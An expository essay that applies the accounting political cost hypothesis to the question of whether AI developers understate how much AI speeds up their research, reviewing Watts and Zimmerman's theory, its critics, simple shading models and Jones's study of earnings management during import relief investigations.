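# The political cost hypothesis and the understatement of AI research acceleration

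## AI research acceleration and what it means to understate it

In accounting research, the political cost hypothesis holds that firms more exposed to political costs choose reports that make those costs less likely. Political costs are losses from government or public pressure, such as a tax, a price control, a lawsuit or a new rule. The hypothesis is part of positive accounting theory, which Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman began in order to explain why firms choose their accounting methods.

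AI developers may now face a similar choice when they report how much AI speeds up their research. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results while they build the next system. Suppose one of them finds that its research moves three times as fast with AI as it would without. Publishing that figure may lead to new rules, an inquiry by legislators, or a pause that the company promised to impose on itself. A figure of one and a half times would probably cause less trouble. The question is whether developers respond by reporting less acceleration than they have measured.

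*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about how much AI is accelerating AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. The report summarises a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed about how far AI would take over AI research, but they broadly agreed that a dramatic acceleration was possible. In one scenario they took seriously, it happens in secret inside the companies, with few visible effects until late.

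Some of that evidence appears in AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, and the extra duties that apply once the developer judges that a model has reached one. Several companies include the ability to automate AI research among their thresholds. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests and risk findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included a staff survey on whether the model could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher.

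### Automation and speed-up

AI research automation is the share of the work of building AI systems that AI does. AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without AI assistance. A high value of either does not guarantee a high value of the other.

The share of AI research that AI does depends on how much human involvement one allows. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI split AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development and put 26 per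 cent of it at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and no area that the company measured had reached level 5.

None of those percentages measures speed. Epoch AI treats the fraction of tasks automated and the help researchers get on each task as separate trends, but some writers merge automation with acceleration. Toner and colleagues define automated AI research as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, so a tool that took over half the work without speeding up progress would not count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from generating ideas to analysing results, whether or not the pace changes. This definition is better for judging reports because it separates automation from acceleration, and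 a developer can be right about one while misleading readers about the other.

Automating much of AI research can speed it up only a little. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that once Claude was producing far more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

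Computing power is another limit. The research group Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine that a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies who thought 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that the main lesson of the interviews was that experiments would probably still hold up progress, because finding better algorithms often means running expensive tests and waiting for them. The interviews also gave a reason to expect the opposite, a large speed-up from little automation. More thinking could extract more insight from the same computing power, through better experimental design and choice of projects. Choosing projects takes a small share of the hours in a research programme, so an AI system that did only that, and did it well, might speed up research a lot.

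Some automated work also adds to output without adding much to progress. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic counts the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise. They were useful, but counting them as four years of research progress would overstate their effect.

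The increase in each researcher's output is often used as a stand-in for both the share of work done by AI and the speed of progress, but it differs from both. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to convert that figure into researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown (Kwa 2026). If a line of code is worth what it was before 2025, all of his economic models give an uplift above two from coding agents alone. He says that this is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output less than doubles the speed of progress wherever computing power is the constraint.

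### What counts as understatement

Understatement is reporting a lower figure, or a weaker finding, than the developer's own evidence supports at the time. A developer whose data indicate a threefold speed-up but who reports a twofold one has understated it, even if better data later show that twofold was correct. The definition does not depend on motive. A company might understate because it fears regulators, because it dislikes hype, or because a cautious lawyer edited the draft, so anyone applying the political cost hypothesis to AI has to establish the motive separately.

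A developer that publishes nothing about AI research acceleration has not understated it, because it has made no claim. Silence may benefit the developer for the same reasons a low figure would, but readers know they have not been told. If the developer has promised to announce when a model crosses a threshold, however, its silence implies that no model has. If its own evidence shows that one has, it has understated the acceleration.

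A developer that has no evidence of how much AI speeds up its research cannot be understating that evidence. A company that fears the answer has good reason not to measure, but there are innocent explanations too. Toner and colleagues observe that companies often lack incentives to spend much on collecting such information. Still, few developers have no evidence at all, since they have records of who or what wrote their code, bills for computing power, and engineers who talk about their work. If a company announces that AI has made no real difference to its research, and its records show otherwise, the lack of a formal study does not excuse the claim.

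Honest measurements of acceleration can also be too low. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this happens in staff surveys. People who get used to AI tools expect more before they call a boost meaningful, and they stop reporting gains on tasks they no longer consider part of their job. Novelty can have the opposite effect. A developer that faithfully reports such a survey is mistaken but has not understated acceleration. It does understate acceleration if it learns of the bias and keeps quoting the uncorrected number without mentioning the bias.

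A developer may also withhold a figure to keep it from rivals. How a company divides its computing power, for instance, may reveal its strategy, and Chan and colleagues accept that some measures should go only to auditors or key government decision makers. Withholding a figure for this reason is not understatement unless the company publishes a lower one in its place. To outsiders, though, it looks the same as hiding the figure from regulators. One clue is whether the company will show the figure in confidence to an official or an auditor. A company that fears competitors may still do so, unless it expects a leak, but one that fears regulation is much less likely to.

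It is harder to judge a developer that reports less acceleration than its own staff believe. Staff opinion is part of a company's evidence, though seldom the best part. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. Anthropic published that number and said that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR had found that software developers can overestimate such gains. This discount is not understatement because Anthropic gave reasons for it, but an unexplained one would be. The less other evidence a developer has, the harder a discount is to justify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its judgement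 of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomy. This shows that the evidence was thin, not that the company departed from it. But a company that did report a weaker finding than such a survey gave would have almost no other evidence to support it.

The hard case is a developer that picks the lowest of several defensible figures. Anthropic's figures show how widely these can differ. The company says its eightfold rise in merged code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its staff estimate a fourfold gain, and the company thinks the true gain is smaller. On automation, Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90 per cent or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code, while its share of the code merged into production is more than 80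 per cent. A company could publish only the lowest figure for each measure, and every figure would pass an audit.

None of those figures is individually lower than the evidence supports, but together they form a range, and a reader who sees only the low end gets a weaker finding than the developer's evidence warrants. Choosing the low figure is therefore understatement when the developer presents it as the result and withholds the rest. It is not understatement when the developer publishes the range, or prefers the low figure for a reason that would still have applied if the same method had produced the highest one. Anthropic passes this test because it published the high figures along with its reasons for discounting them. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what a company would have done had the numbers been different, which outsiders cannot observe. This kind of selection is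 also the closest to what the accounting research describes, where a firm that wants to look less profitable can often do so by choosing among permitted methods, without reporting a false number.

### What the argument needs

The hypothesis carries over from profits to AI research only if four things are true of the same developer at the same time.

A developer gains from lowering the figures in its report only if someone who reads them can impose a cost on it. Regulators, legislators and journalists are the obvious candidates. The developer's own managers also count, because they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in the safety framework, and the company then bears the cost of keeping the commitments it made there.

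The hypothesis also requires that the developer expect a higher political cost once people read its report. Chan and colleagues think that results showing AI outperforming human researchers could stir public concern about unemployment, or about an uncontrollable intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Such concern could plausibly lead to political cost, but high figures also attract money and talent. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies may share information selectively to support a story that draws investment, which would push figures up. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It had set that goal publicly a year earlier, so a modest finding would have meant admitting a miss. A developer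 in that position may well have a stronger incentive to report a high figure than a low one.

The developer must have room to understate the figure. Accountants call this measurement discretion, the freedom to choose the definition, data, method or timing behind a reported number. AI research leaves plenty of it. Epoch AI calls its own 0-to-5 ratings "quite subjective", and a rater who hesitates between "collaborates" and "leads" can choose the lower level without lying. A company could even understate the figure without anyone deciding to, through a series of small judgements that each lean toward a lower figure.

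Finally, shading has to cost less than it saves. Let Δp be the fall in the chance of a political cost when the developer reports the lower figure, and C the size of that cost. Against this saving stand B, the investment and recruits that the higher figure would have brought, and the risk of exposure, which is the chance d that someone finds out times the penalty P in lawsuits and lost trust. Shading pays when

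Δp × C > B + d × P

In an invented example, reporting a lower figure cuts a company's chance of a $1 billion cost from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, an expected saving of $40 million. The company gives up $25 million in investor interest and runs a 5 per cent risk of a $200 million penalty, an expected loss of $10 million. Understating the figure therefore leaves it $5 million better off. If outside evaluators with access to the company's records double the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, the total cost of understating rises to $45 million, and the company does better to report what it found. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. How much this would change the calculation depends on whether they can see the figures the company chose not to use.

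## The political cost hypothesis and the objections to it

The political cost hypothesis began as an explanation of some unexpected lobbying by company managers. In 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets accounting rules for US companies, asked for comments on a plan to have companies publish accounts adjusted for inflation. The plan would have lowered the reported profit of many companies, yet the managers of some very large ones wrote in to support it. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) argued that these managers had reason to want lower reported profits, because high profits attract politicians' attention. They developed the argument in a 1986 textbook. In *Positive Accounting Theory*, Watts and Zimmerman (1990) reviewed the research that followed and answered their critics.

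### Why a company might want to report less profit

Watts and Zimmerman started from the view that politicians can use taxes, price controls, subsidies and regulation to move wealth between groups, and that politicians gain by doing so. Voters who receive the money may vote for those politicians at the next election. Officials who run a new programme get a larger budget. Companies are an obvious source of the money, provided the politician can give voters a reason for taking it.

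Politicians can easily cite a company's high reported profit to justify a new tax or price control, because many people see it as a sign that the company overcharges its customers. Finding out whether the profit came from monopoly, luck, inflation or good management takes work, and few voters will do it, since one vote hardly ever changes what a government does. A company can therefore make such measures less likely by reporting a lower profit, even if nothing about its business has changed.

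Accounting rules often let a company move reported profit to later years. For example, a company that buys a machine may spread the cost evenly over the machine's life or charge most of it in the early years. The total charge is the same, but the second method gives a lower profit now and a higher one later.

Watts and Zimmerman could not observe how much political trouble each company expected, so they used size as a stand-in. They reasoned that a larger company was more exposed to windfall taxes, strikes and regulation, and so more likely to choose accounting methods that push profit into later years. Accounting researchers call this the size hypothesis, and for about a decade most tests of the political cost hypothesis tested the size hypothesis.

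Other parts of the same theory describe reasons to report higher profit. Managers want higher reported profit when their bonuses depend on it or when their company is close to breaking the conditions of its loans. A company that lowers its reported profit for political reasons does so despite these incentives.

### The 1978 test

The Board's proposal, general price-level accounting, restates old costs in current money. Suppose a company bought a machine for $10 million and charges $500,000 of that against profit each year for twenty years. If prices have risen by half since the purchase, the restated charge is $750,000 and profit falls by $250,000. Debt raises restated profit, because inflation reduces the real value of what a borrower owes. A company with old machines and little debt would have reported less profit under the plan, and a heavily indebted one might have reported more.

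Watts and Zimmerman modelled which managers would support the change, using taxes, regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs. The model predicted that large companies would favour the change if it lowered their profit. All other companies would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping cost them enough to make lobbying worthwhile. These included small companies whose profit would fall, because they had little political cost to avoid and would still have to pay for a second set of calculations.

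They tested the model on the roughly fifty letters that companies had sent to the Board, about a third of which supported the plan. The letters fitted the prediction, and the effect of size was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than one time in twenty. But the model left most of the variation in companies' positions unexplained. Sennetti and Litt (2013), in *Persuasion as a Prelude to Proof*, a critical history of the theory, put the share it explained at 0.20.

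Writing these letters was also quite different from shading a report. The companies were arguing in public for a rule that would bind everyone, and none of them had misreported anything. Most US companies did not write to the Board, and the ones that did may have been unusually worried about politics.

In 1984 McKee and colleagues repeated the test and then tried the model on a second set of letters, which the Board received when it published a formal draft of the rule. A model that captured something general about companies should have worked on the new letters too. According to Sennetti and Litt, the explained share fell to 0.09 and the effect of size was no longer significant. The model also misclassified more companies than a blanket prediction that every company would oppose the plan.

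A model based on size can lose to the crude rule even if size matters. Suppose 10 per cent of small companies support a plan and 40 per cent of large ones do. Size then matters a good deal, but the best guess about any company, large or small, is still that it will oppose the plan, so no model based on size could beat the crude rule. The loss of significance is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the 1978 result depended partly on which companies happened to write in the first time.

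### How far a company would shade its profit

The 1978 test could show only which side a company took. A small model shows how much profit a company would hide.

Let x be the company's true profit and r the profit it reports. Investors reward the company with b for each dollar it reports, and politics costs it c for each dollar. Shading the figure costs k(r − x)²/2, which stands for arguments with auditors and the risk of exposure. The square means that hiding $4 million costs four times as much as hiding $2 million. The company chooses r to make this as large as possible:

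br − cr − k(r − x)²/2

Each extra dollar of reported profit brings in b − c and changes the cost of shading by k(r − x). The company does best where the two are equal, which gives

r = x + (b − c)/k

Suppose a company's true profit is $100 million, so x is 100, and b is 0.10, c is 0.14 and k is 0.01. It reports 100 − 0.04/0.01, or $96 million. By hiding $4 million it avoids $560,000 of political cost, gives up $400,000 of value with investors and spends $80,000 on the shading itself, for a net gain of $80,000.

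The company understates its profit only if c is greater than b. If both were 0.14, it would report the full $100 million, although politics would still cost it 14 cents on every dollar. So an accurate report is not evidence that a company faces little political pressure. Bonus plans and loan conditions raise b, and with b at 0.18 this company would report $104 million.

In the model, true profit does not affect the amount of shading, so a company ten times as profitable would hide the same $4 million if it faced the same b, c and k. The size hypothesis therefore has to assume that politics costs larger companies more per dollar, or that they can shade more cheaply. The model also assumes that political cost rises smoothly with the reported figure. Companies would behave differently if the cost jumped at a threshold.

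### Size as a measure of political exposure

After 1978 researchers looked for the effect of size in many accounting choices, such as how companies depreciate machines, value their inventory or account for oil exploration. Sennetti and Litt reviewed nine of these studies, all of which the 1986 textbook had cited in support of the theory, and the effect of size was significant at the usual level in three. Sennetti and Litt are hostile to the theory and make some errors, such as dating Milton Friedman's 1976 Nobel Prize to 1953, but part of their table comes from the textbook itself.

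Three significant results in nine studies are stronger evidence of a size effect than they seem. If size had no effect and the studies were independent, three or more would be significant by chance less than one time in a hundred. Three of the other studies narrowly missed significance, with p-values of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.15.

That calculation assumes that researchers published their failures as readily as their successes. Sennetti and Litt found that all nine studies came from people close to Watts and Zimmerman's group at the University of Rochester, and that all but two appeared in a journal the two men edited. But six of the nine were published without reaching statistical significance, so the journal cannot have rejected every nonsignificant result.

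Christie pooled the tests in 1990 and estimated a probability of 0.99 that size and the theory's other variables help to explain companies' choices. Sennetti and Litt object that he pooled only the tests that had found an effect, which would make his figure weak evidence. Even if they are wrong, the figure shows only that the variables explain something, possibly only a little. In 1981 Zmijewski and Hagerman tried to predict companies' choices across depreciation, stock and a tax credit taken together. They got 40 per cent right, no better than a naive guess.

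The most damaging objection was that the size effect came mainly from the largest firms and the oil industry. Bowen, Noreen and Lacey studied whether companies charge the interest on a building project against profit at once or add it to the cost of the building, and found that size mattered only among oil companies. Deakin, who studied only oil companies, found that size mattered only for the largest 24 and concluded that it was a poor predictor. In 1990, Watts and Zimmerman maintained that the evidence was consistent with the political cost hypothesis, but accepted that the result seemed to hold only for the largest firms and "is driven by the oil and gas industry".

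This is what one would expect if political cost is real and company size measures it badly, though a critic can take it as proof that the theory describes only one industry. The US government controlled the price of oil in the 1970s, and Congress imposed a windfall profit tax on it in 1980, so oil companies faced a specific threat that large retailers mostly did not. The pattern also outlasted that decade. *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies* found that oil companies that expected to profit from the 1990 Gulf crisis lowered their reported quarterly earnings during it.

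Zimmerman himself tested size as a stand-in for political cost in 1983 by looking at tax, one of the few political costs that can be measured. If large companies are more exposed, they should pay a larger share of their profit in tax. Sennetti and Litt report that this pattern held only in some industries and some periods, and that it was reversed among trading companies. They take this as a reason to consider size a poor measure of political cost. But the tax test also has a weakness, because a large company attracts more demands for tax and can afford more lobbyists to resist them, and the tax it pays reflects both.

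The evidence is mixed on whether the largest companies respond most. Daley and Vigeland studied how companies accounted for research and development and found that size mattered less as companies grew. Ball and Foster had already questioned whether size measures political exposure at all, since large companies differ from small ones in many ways unrelated to politics. A large company may have older plant, more cautious auditors or a different mix of businesses, any of which could affect how it keeps its accounts.

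The objections mostly weaken the size hypothesis. To test the political cost hypothesis properly, researchers needed companies whose exposure to political costs they could establish independently, and they later found some that were under government investigation.

### Whether politicians believe the figure

Lowering reported profit is pointless if everyone who matters can work out the true figure. Company accounts normally disclose the depreciation method, and a finance ministry has accountants who could recalculate the profit under another. The 1986 textbook made this problem more awkward by building on research into efficient markets, in which investors see through such choices. Anyone who accepts that research has to explain why politicians would be easier to fool.

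Watts and Zimmerman's explanation is that information takes time and money to get, and that investors have more reason than voters or politicians to get it. An investor who discovers hidden profit can buy the shares and keep the gain. A voter who discovers it gets a tiny share of whatever tax results, and a politician has a more complicated case to explain. This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, not an observation of what politicians do. Tests of the theory measure how companies behave, and a company might understate its profit because its managers wrongly believe that politicians take the figure at face value.

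Companies may also have a reason to understate profit even if nobody believes their reports. Suppose politicians and investors know everything in the model and expect the company to hide $4 million, so they add $4 million to whatever it reports. When it reports $96 million, they correctly conclude that it made $100 million. If it reports $100 million, they conclude that it made $104 million, and it pays political costs on profit it never earned. Understating profit costs the company $80,000, but honest reporting would leave it $80,000 worse off than understating does, so it keeps understating even though nobody is deceived. Economists call this signal jamming.

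Sceptical readers are therefore not enough to make a company report accurately, and they may punish the one company that does. The political reason to understate the figure disappears only when readers can check the true figure for themselves.

### Opportunism and efficiency

Researchers usually state the theory's hypotheses in an opportunistic form, in which a manager chooses an accounting method to gain at someone else's expense. In 1990, Watts and Zimmerman put more weight on the possibility that a company chooses a method because it makes agreements with lenders, managers and others cheaper to write, monitor and enforce. Accounting figures are part of those agreements, and lowering their cost can leave everyone involved better off.

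Ordinary business reasons could also explain why large companies report lower profits, and they are a serious rival to the political explanation. A large company might depreciate its machines quickly because they wear out quickly, or because its lenders trust cautious accounts. It would then report a lower profit than its competitors even if its managers never considered Congress. A study that compares companies by size can't distinguish between the two explanations.

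When a company avoids a political cost, though, opportunism and efficiency overlap. A company that escapes a windfall tax by reporting less profit benefits its managers, shareholders and lenders together, while the public bears the loss. The choice is efficient for the company, but outsiders who rely on the reported figure are worse off whether the motive was opportunism or efficiency.

Timing can help to separate political choices from ordinary ones. If a company adopted a cautious accounting method ten years before a dispute with the government and kept it throughout, the method probably suits the business. There is more reason to suspect a political motive if the company switches in the month that hearings begin. Timing is imperfect evidence, though, because the event that prompts the hearings may also change the business. For example, a jump in the oil price causes political anger and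 also gives companies good commercial reasons to value their oil stocks differently.

A related problem is that a company chooses its debts, bonus plan, size and accounting methods, and each choice affects the others. A study that treats debt as a fixed cause of accounting choices will get the effect of debt wrong if the company borrowed less because it expected its accounts to look poor. Watts and Zimmerman acknowledged this and asked for models that allow for it.

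### Whether any evidence could count against the theory

Christenson made the best-known attack on the theory's method in 1983. He argued that a theory of what managers do is sociology rather than accounting, which is a dispute about labels. His stronger objection drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that it must be possible for an observation to show a scientific theory to be false. Christenson thought Watts and Zimmerman judged their theories by standards too weak to meet that requirement.

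Moyer found in 1990 that large commercial banks do not defer profit, which contradicts the size hypothesis. Defenders of the theory can reply that a bank avoids trouble with the government by reporting more profit, because regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital and reported profit adds to it. In the model above, c is negative for a bank. Sennetti and Litt complain that replies like this let defenders keep the theory whatever a study finds.

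The answer about banks is sensible, and it becomes an evasion only if the theory's defenders offer it after seeing the result and draw no further predictions from it. It implies, for example, that a bank close to the minimum capital requirement should raise its reported profit more than a bank with capital to spare. If the two behaved alike, that would count against the explanation. In any industry, someone who uses the hypothesis has to say which readers can impose political costs, and whether they object to high figures or low ones, before looking at what the company reported.

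In their 1990 reply, Watts and Zimmerman argued partly that critics had "failed the market test", since researchers still used the theory and no better one had appeared. They added that journal referees would have adopted the critics' suggestions if the errors had been important. Keeping an imperfect theory until a better one arrives is reasonable. But the appeal to referees is weak, particularly because Watts and Zimmerman edited a journal that published much of the supporting work. Most of those referees had presumably built their own research on the theory.

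Mouck argued in *The Rhetoric of Science and the Rhetoric of Revolt* (1992) that the theory fell well short of its own methodological standards and owed its success partly to a scientific manner and authority borrowed from other disciplines. Sennetti and Litt make a similar case. They may be right about how the theory spread, which is a good reason to re-examine evidence that an earlier generation accepted too easily. But it would not follow that the oil companies had some other motive.

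In the more useful part of their reply, Watts and Zimmerman asked for models that allow for causation in both directions, tighter links between the theory and its tests, and fewer errors in measuring the variables. Sennetti and Litt regard this as a way of never admitting failure. They contrast it with the response of the accounting researcher Baruch Lev to similarly weak results in a neighbouring field, the study of how reported profit affects share prices. In 1989 Lev concluded that the field had not succeeded and called for a new approach.

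Lev's response was more candid, but Watts and Zimmerman had a point about measurement. Using a noisy measure of a variable usually shrinks the variable's estimated effect. If firm size is only a rough guide to political exposure, exposure could have a strong effect even though size has a weak one. Defenders of any failed theory could make this argument, so it is convincing only if a better measure gives a stronger result.

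### From profit to other figures

The broad claim that large companies report lower profits than small ones has not held up. There is reasonable support for the narrower claim that a company facing a specific political threat will tend to lower a figure it reports, if it can, when that figure is part of the case against it. The figure need not be profit, but some of the narrower claim's premises fit AI developers better than others do.

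The objection to using company size as a measure of political exposure hardly matters here, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems and ranking them by size would show very little. Their exposure changes as legislators open inquiries or abandon bills, so one can instead compare what the same company reports before and after these events.

The account of what politicians gain needs more work. A high profit supports a tax because someone seems to have paid too much, and politicians can promise that the tax will return the money. Voters haven't overpaid for a threefold research speed-up, so a politician who acts on the figure would have to offer protection instead, perhaps from job losses or from systems that nobody can control. Protection can win votes, but so can boasting that the country's companies are ahead, whereas no politician boasts about an oil company's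 profits during a fuel shortage. For AI research, c could therefore be small, or even negative as it is for the banks.

Readers have to rely on the reported figure more often in AI than in financial reporting. Someone who doubts a company's profit can look at its cash flow and share price, and auditors have already checked the accounts. A politician who doubts a developer's speed-up figure has little to check it against, since nearly all the evidence comes from the developers. This makes understatement more likely to work, but it also makes signal jamming more likely. If readers assume that every developer understates its speed-up, a developer that reports it accurately will seem to be moving faster than it is.

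An AI developer has discretion over how it measures research acceleration, which probably makes understatement easier for it than for a company whose auditor can object to its profit figure. This amounts to a lower k. If k were 0.005 in the example, the company would report $92 million instead of $96 million.

Understating profit now also raises reported profit later, which is not true of a speed-up. A company that charges most of a machine's cost in the early years has less to charge in later ones. A developer that reports a twofold speed-up when its data indicate threefold never has to make up the difference. It can keep reporting low figures as long as it uses the same method, though its products may eventually improve too fast for anyone to believe those figures.

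The pressure to report a high figure is harder to compare between the two industries. An oil company in a crisis has customers who need its product, whereas an AI developer may depend on its next funding round to pay for computing power. If that makes the benefit of reporting a high figure, b, larger than the political cost, c, the same reasoning that predicts understatement by oil companies predicts exaggeration by AI developers.

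## Measuring shaded profits during import relief investigations

US producers that wanted protection from imports had a clear political reason to report low profits. An industry could ask the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to investigate whether imports were injuring it, and a finding of injury could lead to a tariff or quota on the competing goods. US trade law listed profit among the signs of injury, so lower profits strengthened the industry's case. Jennifer Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tested whether companies lowered their reported profits while the Commission was investigating.

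Winning protection differs slightly from avoiding a political cost, because these producers wanted the government to act, while the oil companies of the 1970s wanted it to leave them alone. But in both cases a higher reported profit made the government's decision worse for the company, and c in the model above measures that loss.

### Why a low profit helped

Godsell (2015), in *The Market Valuation of Managed Earnings in a Regulatory Setting*, describes how profit affects the decision in antidumping cases, where US producers complain that foreign rivals sell goods in the United States for less than they charge at home. The Department of Commerce decides whether dumping has occurred, and almost always finds that it has. The International Trade Commission then decides whether the dumping has injured the US industry or threatens to, and finds injury in only about half of cases. The outcome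 therefore tends to depend on the injury finding, and the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 lists sales, market share, profits and wages as evidence of injury. The Commission collects this evidence with a questionnaire that asks producers for sales, costs and operating income over the last three calendar years and the current year to date.

The companies Jones studied had sought relief under a different provision, the escape clause. It required no proof of unfair pricing, but it also treated an industry's inability to earn a reasonable profit as evidence of injury.

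Shading profits would not help companies if officials corrected the figures. The Commission's staff could probably have done so, since the six-person team that examines an antidumping petition includes an accountant. But Godsell reports that, in interviews cited by Jones, staff indicated that they did not adjust the financial data companies gave them. Jones argued that officials face little pressure to check because each consumer loses too little from a tariff to organise against it, much as Watts and Zimmerman had explained voters' lack of interest in company accounts. The interviews are better evidence than the argument alone, though they cover only one agency.

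Investors apparently learned to discount a company's reported earnings after seeing it go through a trade investigation before. Godsell compared how closely share prices followed reported earnings in 187 company-years of more recent US trade investigations and in about 213,000 other company-years. The link was no weaker than usual when a company petitioned for the first time, but it was weaker when a company petitioned again or applied to renew its protection, mainly if the company had an above-average following among professional investors.

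### Accruals

Jones used accruals, the accounting entries that make a company's profit differ from its cash flow, to estimate what each company's profit would have been without the investigation.

Suppose customers owe a company $50 million at the end of the year. The company expects 2 per cent of this to go unpaid, so it charges $1 million against profit as an allowance for bad debts. If its managers raise the estimate to 6 per cent, the allowance rises to $3 million and profit falls by $2 million, although the company's cash and the amount customers owe have not changed. If customers then pay as usual, the company can reduce the allowance and report the $2 million as extra profit in a later year.

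Most accruals have nothing to do with shading. A company records depreciation every year without paying anyone, and it records the profit on a credit sale before the customer pays. Depreciation makes total accruals negative for most companies with a lot of machinery, so negative accruals don't by themselves indicate shading. Researchers use a model to estimate a company's normal accruals and subtract them from the total. They attribute the remainder, called discretionary accruals, to managers' choices.

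### The Jones model

Jones assumed that a company's normal accruals depend mainly on its change in revenue and its stock of property, plant and equipment. When revenue rises, customers usually owe the company more, which adds to accruals, although the company may also owe its suppliers more. Property, plant and equipment bring depreciation, which reduces accruals. Her equation for a company in a given year is

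TA/A = α(1/A) + β(ΔREV/A) + γ(PPE/A) + ε

TA is total accruals, ΔREV is the change in revenue since the previous year, and PPE is what the company paid for its property, plant and equipment. A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. Dividing by A keeps the years in which the company was largest from dominating the estimates. ε is whatever the other terms do not explain.

She estimated α, β and γ separately for each company, using only years before the investigation. She then put the company's figures for the investigation year into the equation to predict its accruals. Her estimate of discretionary accruals is the difference between the reported and predicted accruals.

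Take an invented steel company with assets of $1 billion at the end of the previous year. Its plant cost $600 million, and its revenue fell by $100 million during the investigation year. From earlier years, α is 4 (in millions of dollars), β is 0.10 and γ is −0.06. The predicted accruals, as a share of assets, are

0.004 − 0.010 − 0.036 = −0.042

or −$42 million. The company reported a profit of $20 million and a cash flow from operations of $80 million, so its actual accruals were −$60 million. The gap is −$18 million, or −1.8 per cent of assets. On this estimate the company would have reported a profit of $38 million without the discretionary accruals, so it hid almost half of what it earned.

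The estimate is too low if the company also shaded its revenue. Suppose the company caused $20 million of the $100 million fall by holding December sales back until January. With β at 0.10, this lowers predicted accruals by $2 million, so the model counts $2 million of the shading as normal. A later version, the modified Jones model, subtracts any increase in unpaid customer bills from the change in revenue, on the assumption that managers can shift credit sales more easily than cash sales.

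Companies can also make themselves look injured without manipulating their accounts. Godsell describes a 1987 model by Hillman, Katz and Rosenberg in which companies hire more workers and build more capacity before an investigation so that they can point to layoffs and idle plants once it begins. An accruals model cannot detect this, because the companies really do incur the costs. It could also miss a company that assigned more of its overheads to its US business in the questionnaire, since the total profit in its annual accounts would not change.

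### What Jones found

Jones applied the model to 23 producers of cars, carbon steel, specialty steel, copper or footwear that were part of investigations in the first half of the 1980s. In the year the Commission completed its investigation, their accruals lowered profit by more than the model predicted, and the difference was statistically significant. She concluded that managers had lowered reported profits during the investigations.

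The timing of annual accounts only roughly matches the incentive to understate profits, because a company closes its accounts after the year ends, when the Commission may already have voted. But the Commission also looked at part-year figures, and after an escape-clause vote the president still had to decide whether to grant relief. A company that had reported poor quarters in the spring also had some reason not to announce an excellent year in the winter.

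A sample of 23 companies is small, but it can reveal a pattern that a single company can't. Suppose the model typically misses a company's accruals by 3 per cent of its assets in an ordinary year. A gap of 1.8 per cent at the invented steelmaker could then easily be ordinary model error. If the gaps at all 23 companies averaged 1.8 per cent, and the model's errors were unrelated from one company to the next, the typical error in that average would be 3/√23, or about 0.6 per cent. Chance would rarely produce an average gap nearly three times that size.

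The errors are probably related, however, because the companies came from only five industries. The same fall in demand hit every steelmaker at about the same time. If the errors within each industry moved exactly together, the 23 companies would amount to five separate observations, and the typical error in the average would be 3/√5, or 1.3 per cent. An average gap of 1.8 per cent would then not be significant. The errors within each industry were presumably only partly correlated, so the result is probably less certain than it would be with 23 independent companies.

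### Low accruals without shading

The most serious problem for Jones's conclusion is that an industry asking for protection is usually doing badly. Her model allows for falling revenue but not for the other effects of a bad year. A steelmaker whose prices have collapsed, for example, may have to write down unsold steel that is now worth less than it cost to make. The write-down lowers accruals, and because the model is estimated mostly on better years, it won't predict the drop and would count it as discretionary even if the write-down was honest.

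In 1995 Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested Jones's model and several others on samples of companies with extreme financial performance. All the models detected earnings management more often than they should have if no company in the samples had managed its earnings. Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2002) explain why in *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*. A company's accruals depend partly on how its sales are changing, and sales that have just risen or fallen sharply tend to move predictably afterwards. Companies with unusual recent results therefore have unusual accruals, even when their managers have not manipulated them.

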